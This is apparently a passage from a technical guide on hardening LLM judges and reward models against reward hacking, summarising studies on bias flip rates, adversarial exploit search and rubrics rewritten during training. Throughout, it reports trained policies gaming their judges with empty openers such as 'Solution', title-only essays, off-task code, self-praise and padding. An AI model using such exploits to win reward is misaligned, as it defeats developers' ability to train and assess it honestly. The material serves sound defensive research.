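$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Suppose the reward model gives the plain egg answer 1.0 and the self-praising one 2.0. The difference is −1, so $\sigma$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the plain answer's score and lowers the other. Once the plain answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little further effect.

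Zhou and colleagues use an extended version that compares the winner with several losers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_w)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y_w)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(x,y_{l,i})/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. With a single loser and $\tau=1$, the loss reduces to the pairwise loss. Adding losers lets one training example include a padded answer, a flattering one and an over-formatted one to the same question.

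A judge that writes its verdict as text needs different training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the correct verdict, sometimes with reasoning, and training makes that text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its reasoning and verdict several times, and each attempt earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. Zhou and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that also trains many policies, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a deduction of 0.5 for a badly formatted one.

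Whatever training loss is used, the retrained judge must pass the same paired tests as a new prompt, on examples kept out of its training. It must also score ordinary answers as well as it did before.

### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and output YES or NO. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until it was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

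To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each question, kept only its first sentence and labelled it NO. Such a sentence typically only announces what the solution will do. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples.

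The test used ten empty responses that did not appear in the new training examples: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and openers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Zhao and colleagues submitted each one as the answer to every question in five sets of reasoning problems.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
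| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not retrained | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary judge training accounts for most of the drop in the average, even though the model that supplied the labels accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. The added examples matter more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case is important because, in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later moved to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

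The retrained judge remained about as accurate as before. Its agreement with human verdicts on 500 answers was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.91 without the added examples. Accuracy on a public benchmark for such judges fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder version.

Zhao and colleagues also found a repair for mathematics that requires no retraining. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge sees only the answer and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. It helped much less on general reasoning questions (62.3% to 50.1%), where the judge often needs the question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was less dependable. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8%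 to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion one.

All these figures come from fixed responses with no content, so they don't show which exploit a policy would find next under the new judge. The added examples also teach the judge only about the openings of answers. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases near the end, such as a claim to have checked the work, might fool a judge too.

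### Searching for exploits with a second policy

Zhao and colleagues knew what to train against because a policy had already exploited their judge. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a second policy solely to find exploits in advance.

This adversary needs two reward models. Its reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

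where $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is another reward model, $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the question, $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse. The adversary therefore looks for answers that the target rates above average and the other model rates very low.

The method assumes that strong disagreement between the two models signals a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for true quality. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's answers, where disagreement was much greater. They therefore keep only answers whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

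Each surviving answer becomes the loser in a new pair against an above-average ordinary answer, so nobody has to label the pairs. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

Policies could train against the retrained reward models for three times as many steps as against ordinary ones before they showed signs of reward hacking. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed answers because it shows how a policy responds to the retrained model. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

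A failed attack shows only that this particular search has stopped finding exploits. If both reward models score long answers too highly, they will give a padded answer similar scores, and the adversary will get little reward for writing one. The method looks best suited to strange failures that only one of the models has, and less suited to the four common biases, which many scorers share.

### Twelve biases and the verdicts they flip

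For common biases, a developer can start with the list from Zhou and colleagues, which sorts twelve biases into four groups by where the irrelevant feature appears.

| Group | Biases |
|---|---|
| Surface style of the answer | Length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertive tone, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete-looking detail |
| Context around the answer | A claim that most people prefer one answer; a phrase between the two answers that makes the second look like a considered revision |
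| Presentation | The order of the answers |
| Identity | Gender or race mentioned in the answer |

They leave out failures caused by a lack of knowledge, such as missing a wrong square root. None of the twelve covers an answer that includes praise of its own quality; the closest is assertive tone.

To measure the biases, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the stylistic biases, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the stylistic feature to the worse answer and weaken it in the better one. For the other biases, they inserted a sentence or swapped the order of the answers. A stronger model discarded rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer looked better, leaving 4,504 cases. The *flip rate*, which they call the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

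| Scorer | Correct before the change | All biases | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General models with a judging prompt* | | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
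| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 26.9% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 27.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| *Models trained to judge* | | | | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 75.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 30.0% | 43.8% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 35.9% | 38.8% | 26.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 38.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 45.5% |
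| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 45.4% | 68.4% |
| *Reward models* | | | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 21.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 16.6% | 28.1% |
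| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 80.3% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 40.4% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.3% | 26.6% | 31.8% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 20.6% |

The overall figure for reward models covers nine biases, because the two context biases and answer order don't apply to a model that scores one answer at a time.

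Accuracy did not reliably indicate bias in these tests. Two of the reward models were each correct on 83% of the original pairs, but one had twice the flip rate of the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and cleaner training data. Reward models also did badly when the better answer mentioned its author's race or gender, and one of them flipped 55% of its correct verdicts in the race test.

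For the strongest judges, part of the flip rate is probably instability rather than bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a much clearer sign of bias.

A flip rate can also miss damage that matters in training, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The better answer's average lead shrank for all seven reward models, in one case from 8.23 points to 5.76. Training on those scores would push a policy less strongly towards the better answer, even when the order stayed correct.

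### Training on all twelve

Zhou and colleagues then trained new scorers to resist these biases. They took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write extra losing answers that read well but contained a subtle error and showed one of the biased features. For the judge that writes out its verdicts, they used supervised training on 100 examples of reasoning per bias, followed by reinforcement learning. They trained the reward models with a loss that compares the winning answer with several losing ones.

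| Scorer | Training data | Correct before the change | Correct after the change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With biased losers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | With biased losers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Reward model (Llama-3.1-8B) | Ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
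| | With biased losers | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the biased examples. When Zhou and colleagues kept a simpler pairwise loss for the Qwen reward model and added only these examples, the flip rate fell from 33.3% to 14.4%. Changing only the loss lowered it to 30.4%. For the written-verdict judge, the supervised stage alone hardly helped, leaving the flip rate at 26.4%, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 12.7%.

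The retrained judge was slightly worse at general judging than one given ordinary training, scoring 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks, though it still beat the untrained model on all of them. Both reward models scored lower on one benchmark and slightly higher on the other three. Training on a larger share of biased pairs made the judge less accurate on one of these benchmarks without lowering the flip rate. Its agreement with the correct labels was 60.7% with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones and 53.2% with equal numbers.

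All three retrained scorers were more accurate after the researchers injected a bias than before. A scorer that had learned to ignore the biases should do about equally well with and without them. In the stylistic tests, the worse answer always has the biasing feature, as it did in the training pairs, so the scorers have probably learned to count the feature against an answer. SALMON's reward model showed the same pattern with self-praise. Zhou and colleagues did not test cases where the better answer has the feature, such as a question that calls for a table.

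The arithmetic of the pairwise loss makes this outcome likely. Take pairs in which the two answers are equally good apart from the feature, and let $p$ be the share in which the plain answer wins. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score difference equals $p$, so the model learns to penalise the feature by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0 when the plain answer wins half the time, 1.1 when it wins 75% of the time and 2.2 when it wins 90%. At 100% it has no upper bound, and only the length of training and the influence of other examples limit it.

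### Balanced examples and unseen biases

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test the obvious remedy of making the feature appear equally often on right and wrong answers. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions that each included a false claim about what most people choose. The claim pointed to the right answer in half of the questions and to a wrong one in the rest. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing the models for following the claim to a wrong answer, with no bonus for agreeing with it when it was right.

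They also trained a version only on questions where the claim was wrong. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, gave the same answer with and without the claim.

| Training | Claim points to the wrong answer | Claim points to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Only wrong claims | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Half right, half wrong | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The one-sided training taught the model to oppose the claim, so it did worse whenever the claim was true. Balanced training lowered resistance by about four points but avoided nearly all of that damage. For a judge that favours self-praise, balanced training would include pairs in which the better answer praises itself. A developer whose policy already praises its own answers may prefer some imbalance, since a judge that merely ignores self-praise won't discourage it.

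The same experiment tested biases that were absent from training, which Zhou and colleagues couldn't do because their training covered all twelve.

| Misleading cue | Untrained | Prompt that warns against bias | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim (in training) | 63.6% | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| Irrelevant information | 40.6% | 60.2% | 79.7% |
| Claim of authority | 68.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
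| Order of options | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.4% |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that resistance spreads to other misleading content but not to structural features like order. The large gain on irrelevant information is somewhat suspect, because the untrained model's four figures for that cue match to within 0.001 on the validation and test sets, which contain different questions. This looks like a copying error. In their other experiments, the gain in accuracy for this cue was usually smaller, at 1.5 points on medical questions, 4.0 on everyday reasoning and 5.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model, though a different 3-billion-parameter model gained 14.5.

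Retraining didn't always beat the prompt warning. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the warning alone raised resistance to the majority claim from 58.0% to 75.4%, and balanced training raised it to 76.2%. On irrelevant information, the warning did better than balanced training, at 75.8% versus 68.7%.

Supervised fine-tuning was riskier than reinforcement learning in this comparison. It cut the smaller model's accuracy on plain questions from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to chance for two options. In 50 reasoning samples, fine-tuned models used phrases about thinking independently 89% of the time but worked through a calculation or argument only 12% of the time. They had apparently mostly copied the wording of the examples.

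These models were answering questions, not grading other models' answers, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that open-ended judging remains untested. Their results are a reason to train the judge against every known bias, since the training may not transfer to other biases.

### Training a separate model to warn the judge

A developer who can't retrain the judge can train a second model to check its verdicts for bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* with a model called the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. After the judge gives its verdict, the detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and a list of bias definitions, then writes an analysis that ends in Yes or No. If it ends in Yes, the judge receives the analysis and decides again. This can repeat until the detector answers No.

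Yang and colleagues trained detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 analyses written by a larger reasoning model. They kept an analysis only if its conclusion was right, which they could check because they had planted the biases. The detectors covered biases related to length, answer order, majority claims and emotional tone. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on majority claims and 8.5 on emotional tone.

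For LLaMA-3.1-70B as the judge, they compared the detector with a prompt that warned against the biases and with two models trained to judge.

| Bias | Judge alone | Warning in the prompt | Prometheus 2 | Skywork critic | Judge with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 59.2% | 94.0% |
| Answer order (consistency) | 53.4% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| Majority claim | 65.6% | 66.4% | 1.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
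| Emotional tone | 86.1% | 85.6% | 36.2% | 61.4% | 90.0% |

The prompt barely helped with any of the four. Prometheus 2, an open judge, was right only 1.4% of the time when a false majority claim favoured the wrong answer.

The detector's lead over the prompt averages 12.8 points, but only about 5 without the length test. That test is unusually easy to game because the correct option is a bare number of about two tokens, while the wrong one is a worked solution averaging 139. A detector could do well by learning that the short answer is right, and Yang and colleagues report that a version trained only to output Yes or No did learn this shortcut. LLaMA-3.1-8B's results also suggest the shortcut. With the detector, it answered 92.0% of the length questions correctly but got both the original and altered versions right only 44.0% of the time. On nearly half the questions, it was right only after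 the correct answer had become the short one. Some of the benefit carries over to other subjects. The detector had seen length bias only in mathematics, yet it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%.

An analysis of the suspected bias helped GPT-4o more than a warning alone. Telling it only that its verdict looked biased raised its accuracy on the length test from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full analysis raised accuracy to 91.2%. Larger judges were more likely to keep their original verdict after a warning.

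False alarms could be a problem during training. The best detector was right about 83% of the time on a test where half the verdicts were biased. If only 15% of verdicts are biased and the detector is equally accurate on biased and unbiased verdicts, more than half of its warnings will be wrong. Each check also takes about 6.6 seconds and costs about $0.0024. Checking 256 rollouts a step for 500 steps would cost roughly $300, or ten times as much if the judge rules on ten criteria separately. The detector works by comparing options, so a developer would have to adapt it for a judge that sees one answer at a time.

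### Training a critic alongside the policy

All of these methods prepare the scorer before the policy trains on it. *RLAC* (2025) instead trains the two together. Its critic, a language model, reads each answer and picks the criterion the answer is most likely to fail. An external check then decides whether the answer does fail it. Because the critic improves along with the policy, a policy that learns to satisfy one criterion should soon face another.

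This also takes less work, because the system checks one criterion per answer instead of the whole rubric. *RLAC* reports better results than competing methods on factual writing and code, with fewer checks, and finds that training the critic was essential to these results.

The external check keeps the critic accurate. Factual claims can be looked up and code can be run. *RLAC* describes the method as likely to extend to stories and scientific writing, but no comparable check can confirm that a story is dull. If another AI judge did the checking there, its biases would enter the reward, as the current judge's do now, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

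### Whether a retrained judge still follows its prompt

A developer may need to patch the prompt again later, so it matters whether retraining makes a judge less responsive to new instructions. Several results suggest that it does, but none measures this directly. JudgeLM's scores hardly changed under a new prompt. Specialised judges did poorly in tests by Zhou and colleagues, with flip rates of 24–42%, but general models of similar size had rates of 22% and 27%, so the effect of specialising is unclear. Even a judge that is easily misled by formatting can follow instructions well. Zhao and colleagues tested the specialised judges only with their default prompts, so those tests can't show how the judges respond to different ones.

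If every training example has the same instructions, training may not teach the judge to use them, because they never help to predict the correct verdict. Wang, Zhao and colleagues deliberately used the same effect when they made a misleading claim useless for predicting the answer.

The remedy is to make the verdict depend on the instructions, as SALMON did by reversing some of its principles. Someone retraining a judge could do the same on a small scale by including the same pair of answers twice with opposite labels, once with an instruction to prefer the more concise answer and once with an instruction to prefer the more detailed one. Such pairs can also be used to test the judge before and after retraining. If it reversed its verdict on 90 of 100 pairs before and on 60 after, prompt patches will be much less effective on the retrained judge.

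### What retraining costs

Without the judge's weights or a fine-tuning service, the developer is left with a detector, a different judge or a better prompt.

Labels are easy to get when the exploit is easy to produce. Zhao and colleagues made 20,000 examples by cutting solutions short, and Bukharin and colleagues needed about 1,000 pairs a round and no human labels. The leniency that Mahmoud and colleagues found is harder to label, because someone has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Their panel of frontier models could make those decisions, but the retrained judge would also learn the panel's mistakes.

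The delay from retraining depends on the judge's size and the number of rounds. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. A judge ten times larger would need far more. Adversarial training requires a reinforcement learning run for the adversary and a new reward model in every round. During retraining, the developer must either pause the policy's training or let it continue on scores known to be wrong.

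A new reward model may also use a different scale. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so two equally good reward models can differ by any constant. The constant drops out in GRPO, but the spread of the scores still matters when the reward has other terms. If the new scores vary twice as much as the old ones, a fixed length penalty has half as much influence as before. The developer should rescale the new scores to match the old ones on a common set of answers before switching.

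Sometimes the developer also has to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint. If 90% of the policy's answers contain the exploit, only 57% of groups of eight answers include a clean one for the corrected judge to favour. At 99%, fewer than 8% do, and training on the new scores will remove the exploit very slowly. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread discards any real progress the policy has made since, so the decision depends on how early the developer noticed the exploit.

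## Changing the judge's instructions while the policy is training

A developer can change the judge's prompt or rubric between training steps. The policy keeps its weights, including any exploit it has learned, but the same answers now earn different scores. This makes the training log harder to interpret, and a bad edit can harm the policy for hundreds of steps before anyone notices.

### Reading the reward curve after an edit

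Suppose the policy's answers average 0.70 at step 200. The developer then adds a criterion against self-praise, and at step 300 the average is 0.55. The drop doesn't show that the policy got worse, because the rubric changed too. To separate the two effects, the developer can regrade saved answers from step 200 under the new rubric. If those average 0.45, then

$$\underbrace{0.55-0.70}_{\text{change in the log}}=\underbrace{(0.55-0.45)}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{(0.45-0.70)}_{\text{rubric}}$$

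The policy has improved by 0.10 under the new rubric, and the edit alone lowered the scores by 0.25. Both sets of answers should come from the same questions. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, regrading 400 answers gives an average with a standard error of about 0.01.

The two effects can differ greatly in practice. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tracked one question about cellulose filter paper through a training run in which their system, HarnessRL, repeatedly revised the rubric. Between steps 130 and 260, the average score of the policy's answers fell from 100.0 to 32.8, while a reference judge's estimate of their quality rose slightly, from 58.1 to 61.0.

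An overall drop in scores does no harm under GRPO as long as the judge grades the whole group with the same instructions, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group. If the instructions change while the judge is grading a group of eight equally good answers, the four graded under the old instructions might average 0.70 and the other four 0.45. The first four would then get an average advantage of +0.125 and the rest −0.125. New instructions should therefore take effect only at the start of a step.

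Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is more sensitive to a change in the judge's instructions. It compares each score with a prediction from another model, which is trained alongside the policy. After a sudden change, the predictions are out of date, and most answers score higher or lower than predicted until that model adjusts.

### How long the policy takes to unlearn an exploit

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that helps to estimate how quickly a corrected score removes an exploit. At each step, an answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\eta$ is the strength of the update, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For an answer $y_e$ with the exploit and an equally good answer $y_c$ without it, the odds after $T$ steps are

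$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y_e)}{\pi_T(y_c)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_e)}{\pi_0(y_c)}+\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r_t(y_e)-r_t(y_c)\big]$$

The exploit's score advantage adds up over the run, and a new rubric doesn't erase the advantage already accumulated. If the exploit earned an extra 0.3 at each of 100 steps, the total is 30 when the developer revises the rubric.

| Net effect of the exploit on the score after the patch | Steps needed to return to the original odds |
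|---|---|
| 0 (the patch only removes the bonus) | Never |
| −0.05 | 600 |
| −0.30 | 100 |

The middle row matches the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.5, a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. That penalty is barely enough to remove the exploit's reward advantage, so the policy could take most of a run to unlearn the exploit.

Real training won't match these numbers closely, because GRPO rescales advantages within each group, and a group in which every answer contains the exploit provides no training signal about it. But a patch written mid-run should still have to make the exploit lower an answer's score, not just stop raising it.

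### Meta Policy Optimization

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second language model rewrites the judge's rubric at regular intervals during training. The policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge and the rewriter were versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 or 72 billion parameters.

In the main experiment, they trained the policy with PPO on 26,013 writing assignments, in batches of 64. After every ten batches, the rewriter received a random sample of recent answers with their assignments, the judge's scores and the current rubric. This produced 40 rewrites over the run, each in three stages:

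1. Analysis: the rewriter checks whether the scores were right and looks for loopholes that the policy may be using.
2. Refinement: it writes a revised rubric for each sampled answer, with new criteria, more detailed descriptions or a different range of points.
3. Merging: it combines these revisions into one rubric, which the judge then uses.

The judge gave 3 out of 5 points to a sampled answer that read "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction." The assignment was an essay about the U.S. Drug Enforcement Agency. In the analysis stage, the rewriter noted that there was no essay to score. In the refinement stage, it proposed a 10-point criterion that gives no points to answers that are off topic and far too short.

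Kim and colleagues compared this method with training under three fixed prompts: the simple prompt that their method starts from, a detailed expert rubric for grading student essays, and a prompt that AutoPrompt, an automatic optimiser, had refined with GPT-4o. GPT-4o then compared the policies' essays in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. A policy that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons. Each row below is a separate contest with an average rating of 1,000, so ratings are comparable only within a row.

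| Judge | Rubric rewritten during training | Starting prompt | Expert rubric | AutoPrompt | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 794 |
| 72 billion parameters | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 889 |

The rewritten rubric gave the best result in both rows. The 706 result comes from a run that collapsed. Under the expert rubric, the policy learned to write only a title, and the larger judge often gave this 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two more attempts failed in the same way, but they used the same random seed, so they add little evidence. The smaller judge did well with the same rubric, so neither a detailed rubric nor a larger judge guarantees protection against exploitation.

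Kim and colleagues also tested a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 earlier training runs, partly in response to exploits by the same policy. It tells the judge to lower the score for text that is unfinished, largely not in English or full of nonsense. The automatically rewritten rubric also beat this prompt, by 145 points with the smaller judge (winning about 70% of comparisons) and by 61 points with the larger (about 59%).

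All these ratings come from GPT-4o, so if it shares a bias with the judge, it will give the highest rating to the policy that exploits that bias most. The results on summaries of U.S. bills suggest this is a real concern. GPT-4o rated the AutoPrompt policy highest, at 1149 to 1079, but the policy trained with rewritten rubrics scored higher on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human-written summaries (48.0 against 45.9). Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured a policy trained on a rubric it had helped to write, though they did not test this.

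Two other tasks had human labels or known answers. On moral judgements about everyday situations, the policy trained with rewritten rubrics agreed with the community's verdict 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the starting prompt and 58.7% for AutoPrompt. On competition mathematics, the figures in the same order were 50.4%, 48.8% and 49.3%, and differences that small could be due to chance. These tasks provide better evidence that rewriting helps, but they measure accuracy, not exploits.

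The evidence about exploits is mostly anecdotal. Kim and colleagues report that their policies also began at times to write only titles, very short answers or text in Chinese, and that later rewrites dealt with these cases. These failures are blatant, and it's less clear that a rewriter would notice flattery or padding if it shared the judge's biases, as it might when both are the same model. Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge's size mattered more than the rewriter's, but their figures show the opposite. Using the larger rewriter instead of the smaller one added 32 and 52 rating points, while using the larger judge added only 12 and 32.

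They also regraded 1,000 essays from one of their policies under rubrics from different stages of the run. The later rubrics tended to give lower scores, which shows that the rubric became stricter. Regrading the same essays this way makes it possible to interpret a reward curve when the rubric changes mid-run. It doesn't show that scores fell more for exploiting essays than for honest ones.

The maximum score also changed, from 5 points in the starting prompt to 125 across the nine criteria of the final essay rubric. Kim and colleagues divided scores by the maximum to make their plotted curves comparable, but they trained on the raw points. As the maximum grew, any part of the training objective with a fixed size, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, would count for less. Part of the gain over the fixed prompts could therefore come from a stronger training signal. Repeating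 the comparison with training on rescaled scores would settle this.

The method doesn't test a merged rubric before the judge uses it, and the final rubrics contain what look like leftovers from individual answers. The essay rubric illustrates its lowest level with an essay that wrongly calls the company CEMEX a sugar producer. The rubric for summaries of bills mentions provisional ballots, which few bills concern. Most of the meaningful changes came in the first five to ten rewrites, so the remaining 30 or so helped little and gave such leftovers more chances to get in.

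### Rewriting rubrics to keep scores apart

Many methods revise rubrics because, as the policy improves, more of its answers satisfy every criterion and the scores stop distinguishing between them. A harder rubric separates those answers again, but it doesn't necessarily close an exploit.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write long research reports. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers to a question and proposes new criteria for the rubric. Some reward strengths that the rubric has missed, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the score for accurate citation. The system then drops any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps the few on which scores vary most. A set of criteria written before training stays in place throughout.

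This selection rule suits telling answers apart, but it is a poor way to guard against exploits. If a share $p$ of the answers in a group violates a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest when half the answers violate the criterion and zero when none or all of them do. The rule would therefore delete a criterion against self-praise as soon as no answer in a group praised itself, although GPT-4.1 could propose it again if the habit returned. It would also delete the criterion if every answer praised itself. A criterion that the judge misapplies could still rank near the top. If half the answers claim to be thorough and the judge believes them, the scores vary as much as possible.

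When Shao and colleagues trained without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks fell by up to 2 points. They removed the new rewards and penalties together, so the comparison doesn't show what the penalties contributed.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy, much as *RLAC* trains a critic. The rubric writer earns four rewards, for criteria that spread the answers' scores apart, differ from one another, resemble a rubric prepared in advance, and help the policy improve an answer when it revises with them. The last two are meant to keep the rubrics from drifting towards exploitable criteria. The paper reports higher benchmark scores than with fixed rubrics, but none of the four rewards directly measures whether a criterion stops an exploit.

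The paper also describes a version with no prepared rubric, which uses the new rubric itself to judge whether a revision improved the answer. A criterion that is easy to exploit could do very well on that test, because the policy could easily raise its score on that criterion.

### Looking for exploits first

Li, Song and colleagues' method, CARE, keeps the two aims separate and deals with exploits first. It depends on having a good answer to each question, called an *anchor*. GPT-4.1 wrote the anchors before training, with the rubric in view. Two frontier models checked 10,000 of them for errors and unsafe content, and the researchers kept only those that both models accepted. People later approved 199 of a sample of 200.

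During training, Qwen2.5-72B compares the highest-scoring answer to each question with its anchor. It looks only at the criteria the answer satisfied, since the policy can't have exploited a criterion it failed. If the answer earned credit in a way the anchor did not need to, the model rewrites the criterion or adds a new one marked "Resist". An answer that fails a Resist criterion scores zero overall. If the model finds no exploit, it looks for the biggest difference in quality between the two answers and uses it to sharpen the rubric.

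In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy wrote Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring the script to be a sports broadcast, not a program. The researchers sorted the exploits that CARE found into 24 types, including padding by repetition, formatting in place of substance, and comments that praise the answer itself, with no separate type for flattery.

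Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 9,000 questions and scored by how often a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, preferred its answers to the anchors on 300 held-out questions. Variants of the method show what each part contributes.

| Rubric during training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | Win rate against the anchors over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 | 81.2 | Peaks near step 100, then falls |
| Sharpening only | 9.3 | 81.1 | Rises fast, peaks near step 200, then falls |
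| Exploit repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 | Fairly stable, but levels off early |
| Exploit repair without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | Fairly stable, below repair with the veto |
| Exploit repair without the anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | Well below repair with the anchor |
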